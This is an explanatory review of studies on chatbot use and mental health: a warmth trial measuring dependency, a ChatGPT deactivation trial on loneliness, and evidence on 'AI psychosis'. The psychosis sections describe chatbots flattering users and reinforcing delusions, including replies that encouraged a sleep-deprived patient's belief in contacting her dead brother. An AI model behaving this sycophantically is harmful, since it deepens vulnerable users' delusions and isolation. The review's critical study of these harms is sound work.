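The researchers let everyone choose between saying goodbye to the bot and finishing the study at once, so that they would not rely only on self-reported feelings. Saying goodbye took extra time for the same pay. In the four-week experiment, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also fairly common with the coldest bot, perhaps because people were curious how it would respond. As a result, goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between the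 warm and cold bots.

Researchers who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play a game he enjoys less and less. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes the Institute's results as "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

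Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individuals by fitting two trend lines for each person. The liking line used daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the bot was, and the wanting line used weekly ratings of separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45% | 13% |
| **Liking fell** | 23% | 19% |

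In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 42%, so if the two were unrelated, we would expect about 29% (0.68 × 0.42) to have this profile. The observed share is lower because wanting and liking tended to move together. The 23% figure therefore doesn't show that chatbots are unusually likely to separate wanting from liking. Comparing people randomly assigned to different bots is more informative.

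### How many people must use a warm bot for one more to fit the profile?

The *number needed to harm* is a measure from epidemiology. It estimates how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be harmed, and the formula is

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure).

The profile was 4.3 percentage points more common with the warm bots than with the cold ones, so switching 23 people from a cold bot to a warm one would add about one person with the profile. The overall share was 23%, so the shares were probably around 21% with the cold bots and 26% with the warm ones.

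The rate of harm was 9.1 percentage points higher among people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot than among people who discussed policy with a cold one, which gives a number needed to harm of 11. This comparison reasonably approximates the difference between using a companion chatbot and using a plain assistant, but both groups used a chatbot.

Both numbers are imprecise. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% interval for the effect of warmth runs from about 0.2 to 8.5 points, or from one extra person in several hundred to one in 12. For the combination, the interval is roughly 3 to 15 points, or from one extra person in 30 to one in 7. The first version of the paper gave 20 and 12 instead of 23 and 11, a small change compared with the width of these intervals.

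The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. In the first version, the result for emotional conversation on its own was significant on such a test (p = 0.037). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.074, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

### Why the profile is not a diagnosis

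"Harm" here means that one line rises while another falls, however slightly. A woman whose rating of the bot falls from 80 to 78 while her sadness at the end of conversations rises from 5 to 9 has the dependency profile, although she is barely attached to the bot. A man whose sadness stays at 90 all month, and who cancels plans to keep talking, might not have it. The team also analyzed how steep the lines were and found larger gaps between wanting and liking in the companion-like conditions, so the effect isn't only a result of counting tiny changes.

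Clinicians diagnose an addiction from signs such as loss of control and damage to work, health or relationships. The profile measures none of these, and it can't show whether people would have kept using the bot without being paid. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that such bonds can be personally meaningful, but that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

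At the end of the month, people who had talked to the warm bots were about 6 points more inclined to seek companionship or support from AI in future, and those who had discussed personal matters were about 7 points more inclined than those who had discussed policy. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. These results measure intentions rather than behaviour, but they come from comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

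### Effects on mental health

Before and after the month, people filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. In the first version of the paper, the 95% interval for the difference between the warm and cold bots was −0.10 to 0.06 SD for emotional health and −0.04 to 0.13 SD for social health. These intervals are narrower than those in most other chatbot trials with null results, and they make it unlikely that warmth causes an average harm of much more than 0.1 SD over a month. The warm bots lifted people's mood more during conversations, though this benefit shrank over the month.

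The topic of conversation may have mattered slightly. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed policy. In the paper's first version, the gap was 0.09 SD. The total number of participants rose by only two between versions, which can't explain a one-third drop, so the estimate presumably depends on how the researchers scored or analysed the answers and is best treated as tentative.

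Even if the gap is real, it could mean either that emotional conversation harmed people or that policy conversation helped them. To find out which, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one conversation. Compared with those people, emotional health was 0.09 SD higher after a month of policy conversation and about the same after a month of emotional conversation. The researchers conclude that emotional conversation was a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

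That conclusion depends on comparing people across experiments, but the researchers randomised them only within each experiment. Adults who sign up for a month of daily tasks may have steadier routines or more free time than those who sign up for one conversation and a follow-up. Adjusting for their initial scores removes only part of such a difference.

The randomised gap of 0.06 SD between policy talk and emotional talk is consistent with two explanations. If the people in the four-week experiment would have improved by 0.09 SD more than the other volunteers whatever they talked about, then policy talk did nothing and emotional talk made people 0.06 SD worse. If the two sets of volunteers would otherwise have changed equally, then policy talk helped and emotional talk had little effect.

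The same caution applies to the goodbyes, which 44% of people chose to say after a month, compared with 28% in the single-conversation experiment. Repeated contact is a likely reason for the difference, but people who volunteer for a longer study may also be more willing to spend an extra minute saying goodbye.

### Were some people more susceptible?

Prior habits and attitudes strongly predicted attachment. In the first version of the paper, heavy users of AI reported about 11 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and were 20 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People with poorer social health found the bots less engaging but wanted more AI companionship afterwards. We would expect this pattern if loneliness makes people seek out chatbots even when they don't much enjoy them.

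These traits predicted how people responded to the bots in general. The researchers also ran 104 tests of whether any trait changed the effect of combining warmth with emotional conversation, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. This is only weak evidence that the traits don't change the effect. Even when a trait splits a sample in half, estimating the difference in effect between the halves as precisely as the overall effect takes about four times as many people, and correcting for 104 tests makes moderate differences even easier to miss.

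### From an open model to commercial chatbots

The researchers needed a model whose activations they could alter, so they couldn't use the leading commercial chatbots. They describe theirs as several orders of magnitude smaller than the most advanced systems. A more capable chatbot might be funnier, notice more about the user and use its memory better. It could be more appealing at the same level of warmth, and people might tolerate more warmth from it.

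To relate their multipliers to real products, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another language model score the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored about the same as Llama with a multiplier of +0.28, which is slightly closer to the peak at +0.5 than to zero.

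This places ordinary chatbots within the range that the trial tested, which makes the results more relevant to them. But a single reply to a test prompt is limited evidence of how a product behaves. It leaves out voice, months of shared history and the hidden instructions that companies add, and the comparison includes no models from 2026. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose between warmer and more professional tones, so outside a trial, people partly set the dose of warmth themselves. Surveys of warmth are therefore as open to reverse causation as surveys of hours.

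## A trial that took AI assistants away

A trial that gives people a chatbot for a few weeks provides little evidence about people who have relied on one for years. A *deactivation trial* randomly assigns some existing users to stop for a time. Economists have used this method to study social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) also applied ordinary survey and panel analyses to their participants, and the results were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

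Zhao and colleagues published a deactivation trial of AI assistants in November 2026. Dora Zhao had already studied companion chatbots, but she told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that companionship is a small fraction of what people use AI assistants for. Nobody had settled how the more mundane uses affect people.

### Fourteen days or one

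The team recruited 625 people in the United States who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Most (84.4%) used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most participants were therefore more like Dana, the invented user who gets help with her work, than like Tom, who confides in his chatbot.

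The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. They balanced the groups on how heavily and for how long people had used ChatGPT. People who kept to their break earned at a rate of $40 a week, which came to $80 for 14 days and $5.71 for one day.

Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services. It also checked their ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from a phone. It couldn't detect the use of other assistants' phone apps, so the team relied on participants to report that themselves.

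Among the 500 people who answered the final survey, about 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group completed their breaks. Of everyone assigned, about 70% of the two-week group and 68% of the one-day group are known to have complied. The main analysis compares people by the break they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it, so cheating would usually make the estimated effect too small.

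The comparison group's one-day break meant that everyone had joined a study about giving up AI. If the comparison group had taken no break, its members could have guessed that the researchers expected the others to improve, and they would have had less reason to stay in the study. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from Allcott and colleagues, whose comparison group left Facebook or Instagram for one week while the others left for six. Because both groups in the AI trial took a break, it measures the effect of 13 extra days without assistants.

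### Less loneliness, more company, the same mood

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published p-values.

| Outcome | When | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | During the break | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) |
| Loneliness | Two weeks after the break | −0.16 (−0.30 to −0.03) |
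| Social support | During the break | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | During the break | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | During the break | 0.13 (−0.01 to 0.27) |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | During the break | −0.05 (−0.20 to 0.11) |
| Emotional state | Two weeks after the break | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| Broader wellbeing | Two weeks after the break | 0.07 (−0.06 to 0.19) |

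Loneliness fell slightly, and people reported more contact and support. Time spent socialising did not rise significantly on average, but the gap between the groups grew by 0.024 SD a day, or about 0.3 SD over the break. Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change detectably during the break or afterwards, although the follow-up estimates do not rule out improvements as large as the fall in loneliness.

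The estimates of 0.10 and 0.16 SD come from different statistical models and partly different people, and their intervals overlap heavily, so they don't show that the benefit grew after the break ended.

The estimate of 0.10 SD may also be too high. Dolan points out that the team planned the trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD. Repeated measurements made it possible to detect smaller effects, but an estimate still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, only about one in five trials like this one would find a significant fall in loneliness, and each of those would overstate the effect by at least three quarters.

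### Daily time and length of use

A two-week break cuts more hours of use for someone who spends three hours a day on ChatGPT than for someone who spends 20 minutes. If more hours cause more harm, the heavier user should benefit more from stopping.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that daily usage time altered the effect of the break on loneliness (a coefficient of 0.002, p = 0.97), but the effect did vary with how long people had held a ChatGPT account (−0.109, p = 0.02). If both coefficients are per standard deviation, they imply the following effects.

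| | 1 SD below average | Average | 1 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By daily time | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| By length of use | +0.01 | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On these figures, people with new accounts gained nothing from the break, and those who had used ChatGPT longest gained twice the average.

The result for daily time is evidence against a steep rise in harm with each hour, but it is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.97 might suggest, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.09. If harm were exactly proportional to daily time, someone with twice the average use would gain 0.20 SD from stopping. The coefficient would then be −0.10, just outside the interval, if the SD of daily time equalled its mean, or −0.05, well inside it, if the SD were half the mean. Participants also estimated their own daily time, and random errors in those estimates would pull the coefficient towards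 zero.

The trial also did not randomly assign people to be heavy or light users. Freelancers who work alone, for example, might use ChatGPT for hours and have no colleagues to turn to when they lose access, so they would gain little from a break even if heavy use had made them lonelier. Two weeks may also be too short for the heaviest users to rebuild a social life.

Even so, the finding does not fit well with the idea that more hours of use cause more harm. Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier. If the extra time had caused that loneliness, we would expect heavy users to benefit most from losing access. Zhao and colleagues' result is what we would expect if lonely people simply chose to talk for longer.

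The result for length of use may be because people gradually build AI into their routines. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes since 2023 may no longer think of ringing her sister for them, as a newcomer still would. But people who signed up early also differ from later users in many other ways, such as their jobs and interest in technology, that could affect how they respond to a break. Randomisation makes the comparison fair within each group, but it doesn't explain why the two groups differ.

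The trial also doesn't establish that years of use matter more than hours per day, even though only one of the two results was significant. The two coefficients differ by 0.11, with a standard error of roughly 0.07 if the estimates are independent. Chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. The trial does give a reason to measure years of use in future studies.

### Did the break cause the change?

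Participants knew how long their break was and rated their own loneliness, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel closer to other people and answered accordingly. The comparison group's one-day break reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a day without ChatGPT hardly feels like a sacrifice. In the follow-up survey, the two-week group reported a lasting drop in AI use that their recorded usage did not clearly confirm, which hints at such bias. But participants did not report better moods, as they probably would have if they had wanted to please the researchers.

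The team also departed from its registered plan, which was to compare the groups at the final survey, adjusting for initial scores. The main analysis instead uses all the surveys during the break and adjusts for demographic traits. Zhao and colleagues disclose this and report that a version of the planned analysis gave estimates of similar size and direction, but those estimates may be less certain. The follow-up analysis, which used the simpler method on 442 people, had a standard error of about 0.07 SD. With 500 people at the final survey, the standard error would be about 0.06, so an estimate of 0.10 SD would have an interval that just includes zero. The evidence for an effect during the break therefore depends partly on a method chosen after registration, though the choice is defensible because averaging several measurements reduces noise.

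Uneven dropout is a bigger concern. At the end of the break, 86% of the two-week group answered the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. Two weeks later the numbers were 233 of 306 (76%) and 209 of 319 (66%). The researchers adjusted for this, but their methods can correct only for differences that appear in the data.

A rough calculation suggests that dropout is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it could easily explain part of it. The calculation assumes that the break had no effect, and that people like the 66% who answered the follow-up in the one-day group also answered it in the two-week group. About 14% of the two-week group's respondents are then extra people who would have dropped out if assigned to the one-day break. To create a false difference of 0.16 SD, these extra people would have to be about 1.2 SD less lonely than the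 other respondents, after adjusting for initial loneliness. Nearly all of them would have to be among the people whose loneliness had fallen most.

If using an AI assistant makes people lonelier, their loneliness should return when they start using it again, but the gap remained two weeks later. Perhaps people revived friendships during the break and kept them up. Bias in how people answered, or in who stayed in the trial, would also leave a gap after the break.

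Even a sound estimate of the effect of stopping can't simply be reversed to give the effect of starting. A man who used to ask his colleagues for help may have lost touch with them over three years of using ChatGPT, and two weeks without it won't restore those relationships. In that case the trial understates the harm. But if he phones friends more during the first two weeks because the break is new, the effect might fade by the third month, and the trial would overstate the harm. Stopping can also have effects of its own. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites a review in which people who gave up social media felt more boredom and craving, and a study in which participants became lonelier during the break.

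The sample also limits the result, because it excluded people who would have wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI, and they may be the most attached to it. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant, but it had no role in the design or analysis, and the result was not favorable to its product.

Trials of social media breaks, which go back a decade, are a reason for caution about early estimates. Allcott and colleagues found that five extra weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and five extra weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The average improvement in seven earlier, much smaller trials was 0.11 SD. Reviews disagree about the overall effect. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) pools 35 experiments and finds that restrictions reduced depressive symptoms by about 0.22 SD, but a review described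 by PsyPost found no significant effect of abstinence on mood or life satisfaction. The evidence on dose is also mixed. The Facebook and Instagram effects were no larger for heavier users, but across the 35 experiments, effects on anxiety were larger when initial use was higher. Perhaps the most useful finding is that people moved about three quarters of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, to other apps, according to tracking software. An earlier trial found a larger shift to offline life, but it relied on self-reports, as do Zhao and colleagues' figures for in-person contact.

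### Did people turn to each other for help?

Taking AI assistants away increased people's contact with others and did not detectably change their working time. This suggests that practical use of AI displaces requests to other people. If AI instead saved time that people then spent with friends, removing it should have meant more work and less contact.

In the final survey, the team asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. Software sorted the answers by theme. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed interactions. In 18.8% of answers, people said they had sought out more interaction. Only 7.7%, or about 20 people if everyone answered, said they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes, and others had tried out ideas on colleagues.

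These answers show that the proposed mechanism happens, but not how often, because people may forget small requests or not think them worth mentioning. The published breakdown also has no one-day group for comparison. Some people will see more of their friends in any two weeks of early summer, and those who have just given up AI may credit the break. Other participants mentioned spending less time on their devices (9.2%) or being more present in conversations (8.5%), which are different mechanisms from asking a colleague instead of a chatbot.

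Zhao and colleagues also tested whether social life one week into the break accounted for the fall in loneliness by the end. They estimated an effect of −0.025 SD (−0.057 to −0.001) through time spent socialising and −0.054 SD (−0.104 to −0.010) through satisfaction with social interactions. If causal, the first estimate would explain about a quarter of the 0.10 SD fall, but the trial randomised only who took the longer break, not who socialised more during it. Participants who felt less lonely in the first week may have gone out more as a result. Satisfaction with one's social life is also so similar to loneliness that the two are almost guaranteed to be linked. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it adds little to the simpler finding that contact increased.

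Better support comes from a trial that added AI conversations instead of taking them away. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a comparison group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part, far more than in any of the other trials that assigned people to chat. Those who had the daily conversations enjoyed them but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

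Smaller trials of assigned chatbot use found no such harm, but they could easily have missed it. Guingrich and Graziano randomised 183 people. The French team's registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), called for 10,000, enough to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. With a sample that large, even a very small effect can be statistically significant, so the result doesn't imply that the average participant became much lonelier.

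The comparison group in the French trial had no daily task, a weakness that the smaller trials mostly avoided. Talking about personal matters every day for a month may lower people's spirits whether or not the listener is an AI. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and so make someone less inclined to go out, but keeping a diary might do the same. Researchers could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on problems by adding a third group that wrote about personal matters for the same time each day.

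Still, in-person contact rose when people lost their AI assistants and fell when people took up daily personal conversations with AI. Because both experiments randomized AI use, they are stronger evidence that it displaces time with other people than the correlation between the two in *Living with AI Companions*. Ibrahim and colleagues found no measurable change in time with others, but they compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, so they could not have detected any displacement common to both.

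## Heavy use and delusional ideation

The experiments on loneliness and mood were too small to detect reactions as rare as delusions. The evidence on delusions comes instead from case reports, a survey of psychosis risk, hospital records and a figure from OpenAI.

### Three conditions under one label

People use the phrase "AI psychosis" for at least three conditions. *Delusion-like experiences* are odd beliefs or perceptions that are mild, brief or held with some doubt, such as a passing suspicion that a chatbot's replies contain a secret message for you. Many people have them and never develop a psychotic illness. A *relapse* is the return or worsening of an existing illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. A *first psychotic episode* is the first time someone loses touch with reality through firm delusions, hallucinations or badly disorganised thinking. *Mania*, a state of extreme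 energy with little need for sleep, can also bring delusions, usually grandiose ones.

Evidence about one of these conditions may not apply to the others. If a chatbot makes a man with schizophrenia relapse a month earlier than he otherwise would have, it has harmed him without adding to the number of people who have a psychotic illness. If it gives a million people a fleeting odd idea, it may not have made any of them ill.

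Doctors don't recognise "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, use the term only as a descriptive label. Doctors diagnose psychotic illnesses from their symptoms, duration and any established cause, such as a drug. To justify a new diagnosis, researchers would need to show that psychosis involving chatbots differs from other psychosis in its symptoms, course or treatment.

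Patients labelled with "AI psychosis" have different illnesses. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied the label to 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, eight had unspecified psychosis, and the other six were spread across four other diagnoses. The label also implies that AI caused the illness, which is disputed.

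### From an editorial to hospital cases

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could set off psychosis in people prone to it. According to PsyPost, he argued that this could happen because users are talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine. He had no cases at that point. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes the idea as a gut feeling he had after trying the chatbots.

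Users and their relatives then began writing to Østergaard, and newspapers reported on people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think the chatbots' sycophancy was the most likely cause. He told the university that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was uninteresting until someone tested it. He asked for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments.

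Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, extended the hypothesis to mania. He suggested that chatbots might reinforce an elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage hypersexuality and reduce sleep. To test this, he opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT helped him write a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He acknowledges that this was a single conversation and that he may have steered the chatbot. The conversation is evidence of what ChatGPT would write at the time, but not of how such replies affect someone who is ill.

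### The proposed feedback loop

Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, call the proposed mechanism a "delusional feedback loop". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise combine a vulnerable user, a pattern of heavy engagement and an agreeable chatbot. For an invented man who has just lost his job, the loop might run like this:

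1. He tells the chatbot that the number plates on his street seem to form a pattern.
2. The chatbot treats the pattern as an interesting discovery and suggests ways to decode it, including some he hadn't thought of.
3. The belief now seems better supported. His sister laughed at it, so he talks to her less and to the chatbot more.
4. The conversations run into the night. He sleeps four hours and rarely sees anyone who would tell him he is wrong.
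5. Tired and uncorrected, he finds the belief more convincing. His next message presents it as a fact, and the chatbot elaborates on that.

Some evidence supports the separate steps. Hopkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, though the experiment tested judgements about people's conduct rather than delusions. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that many clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people among possible earlier signs. It is much less clear whether the steps combine into a loop strong enough to make someone ill.

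A simple calculation shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose the man's conviction starts at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each trip round the loop adds *g* times as much as the previous one did. His conviction eventually reaches

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 / (1 − *g*).

| Strength of the loop (*g*) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final conviction | 12.5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

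If the loop is weak, the man's odd idea stays mild. A small increase in his vulnerability or the chatbot's agreeableness can raise *g* from 0.8 to 0.9, which doubles his final conviction. If *g* were 1 or more, his conviction would keep rising until it reached the top of the scale or something outside the loop stopped it. If the hypothesis is right, we would therefore expect something like a threshold, with most heavy users unaffected and a few severely harmed.

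### What the published cases record

News articles about these cases rarely give enough detail to estimate a dose. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases.

| Information | Articles that give it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| How long the person had used the chatbot | 29 (usually "months") |
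| How intensively they used it | 30 (six describe several hours a day) |
| Whether they had a history of mental illness | 24 (12 state one, 4 imply one, 8 deny one) |
| Any alternative explanation | 4 |

The review gives no counts for drug use or sleep loss, two of the most important alternative explanations. It also counts articles rather than people, so a case that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. Most of the articles with a clear outcome concerned suicide, and many cases had reached the press through lawsuits. These figures therefore reflect what journalists report, and we can't use them to estimate how often prolonged use precedes delusions.

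The academic literature describes fewer patients than it seems to. The 35 clinical cases that Abesadze and colleagues refer to in their review are actually publications, including opinion pieces, reviews and a 2005 experiment on people's relationships with computers. Only six report on individual patients, eight people in total. The review's summaries mention a prior psychiatric or developmental condition for seven of the eight, sleep loss for two, and drugs, alcohol, stimulant medication or poisoning for four. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included 119 articles, seven of them about AI psychosis. Six of those seven were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on written scenarios.

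*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed reports, shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis, and was taking a prescription stimulant. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" on call, she began using ChatGPT and asked whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but over another sleepless night it also told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". She entered hospital a few hours later, believing that she could communicate with him.

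She recovered with antipsychotic medication and relapsed three months later. In drug safety research, a reaction that stops when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when they restart it is good evidence that the drug caused it. That reasoning is hard to apply to ChatGPT here because too many things changed at once. Before the relapse, her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, and she had lost sleep while travelling by air. She was also using a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The chatlogs make it plausible that ChatGPT reinforced the delusion, but she was already losing sleep and taking the stimulant before the first conversation.

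Chat logs can help to date events. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with grandiose delusions and hallucinations after a week of total insomnia. Her parents found that she had sent thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier, and that its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. That order of events supports the idea that the chatbot contributed. But she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain.

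*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of logs. Abesadze and colleagues report that it contains 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, and describe the logs as full of flattery, romantic attachment and claims that the AI was sentient. The conversations average 82 messages, so these were heavy users. To find out whether length or flattery led to the delusions, researchers would need to compare these logs with equally long ones from people who did not become delusional.

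### Psychosis risk and frequency of use

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific in July 2025. The researchers measured psychosis risk with a 21-item questionnaire on unusual experiences and the distress these cause. Of the 846 people in the final sample who had used generative AI, 241 (28%) scored above the cutoff for elevated risk. That is a far larger share than will ever develop a psychotic illness, and the researchers stress that a high score only suggests a clinician should look further.

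| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83) |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.25) |
| Usually spends over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (0.84 to 2.08) |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 (2.24 to 4.24) |
| AI provides facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 (3.59 to 11.15) |
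| AI communicates things only I can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% | 4.12 (2.71 to 6.26) |
| AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% | 2.57 (1.80 to 3.66) |

People at elevated risk of psychosis used AI more often, but their sessions were not clearly longer. The paper's abstract lists use for more than 30 minutes as a significant difference, but the results contradict this. Session length matters because most accounts of the feedback loop involve long, immersive conversations. The single cutoff at 30 minutes is too crude to rule out a link between such conversations and psychosis risk, since it puts 40 minutes and six hours in the same category. Psychosis risk did not differ between people who had used AI and people who never had.

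The odds ratios aren't adjusted for anything, even age or gender. Among people who used AI several times a day, 47% had elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users, a risk ratio of about 1.8. The E-value for that ratio is about 3, so it would take a stronger confounder to explain away this association than the one in the survey of depression among daily users. Social isolation or severe insomnia might be strong enough. The more serious problem is that the illness may have caused the heavy use, a possibility the E-value doesn't address.

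The results on delusion-like interactions partly reflect overlap between the two questionnaires. Someone who generally suspects that others want to harm them will score higher on psychosis risk and is also more likely to agree that AI has given them facts about this harm. The belief that powerful people want to control the world through AI may be a political opinion rather than a symptom. Careless answers can also distort the results for rare beliefs. If 3% of respondents agreed with everything, they would be placed in the elevated-risk group and appear to have every delusion on the list. Buck and Maheux removed 44 people who failed attention checks, which should have excluded some careless respondents. Their survey is reasonable evidence that people with psychosis-like symptoms talk to AI about them, but not that the conversations cause or worsen the symptoms.

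### Hospital records

Unlike online surveys, hospital records contain clinicians' diagnoses. Bergson and colleagues searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read the matching notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

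The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new ones in only three, all previously healthy. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusion, and one patient fitted no category. Twenty-four of the patients had previously received outpatient psychiatric treatment, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients who used chatbots for ordinary things. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots. But doctors may also record chatbot use more often in first episodes, because they take a fuller history from new patients and are looking for a trigger. At least five of the 17 first-episode patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before, presumably for something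 other than psychosis.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

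Neither study gives the risk of using a chatbot. The Vanderbilt figure is 0.013% of all mental health patients, but clinicians will have asked few of the others about AI and recorded the answer. Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls its count the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right about harmful use in general, but the count could also include patients whose chatbot use made no difference, because the reviewers had only brief notes to judge from. Bergson and colleagues call theirs a cohort study, but it doesn't compare how often chatbot users and non-users became psychotic, which is needed to estimate an effect.

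The timing of the Vanderbilt cases hints at a link with GPT-4o, a model with a documented sycophancy problem. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released it in May 2024. That period made up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. But chatbot use also grew enormously over those years, and clinicians heard much more about AI psychosis. Aarhus University reports that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of a similar rise in the Danish records.

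### When the illness causes the heavy use

Reverse causation is a bigger problem here than in research on loneliness. Lonely people may chat somewhat more, but early mania can sharply increase someone's use within days. It makes people talkative, full of plans and awake late at night, when a chatbot may be the only thing available to talk to.

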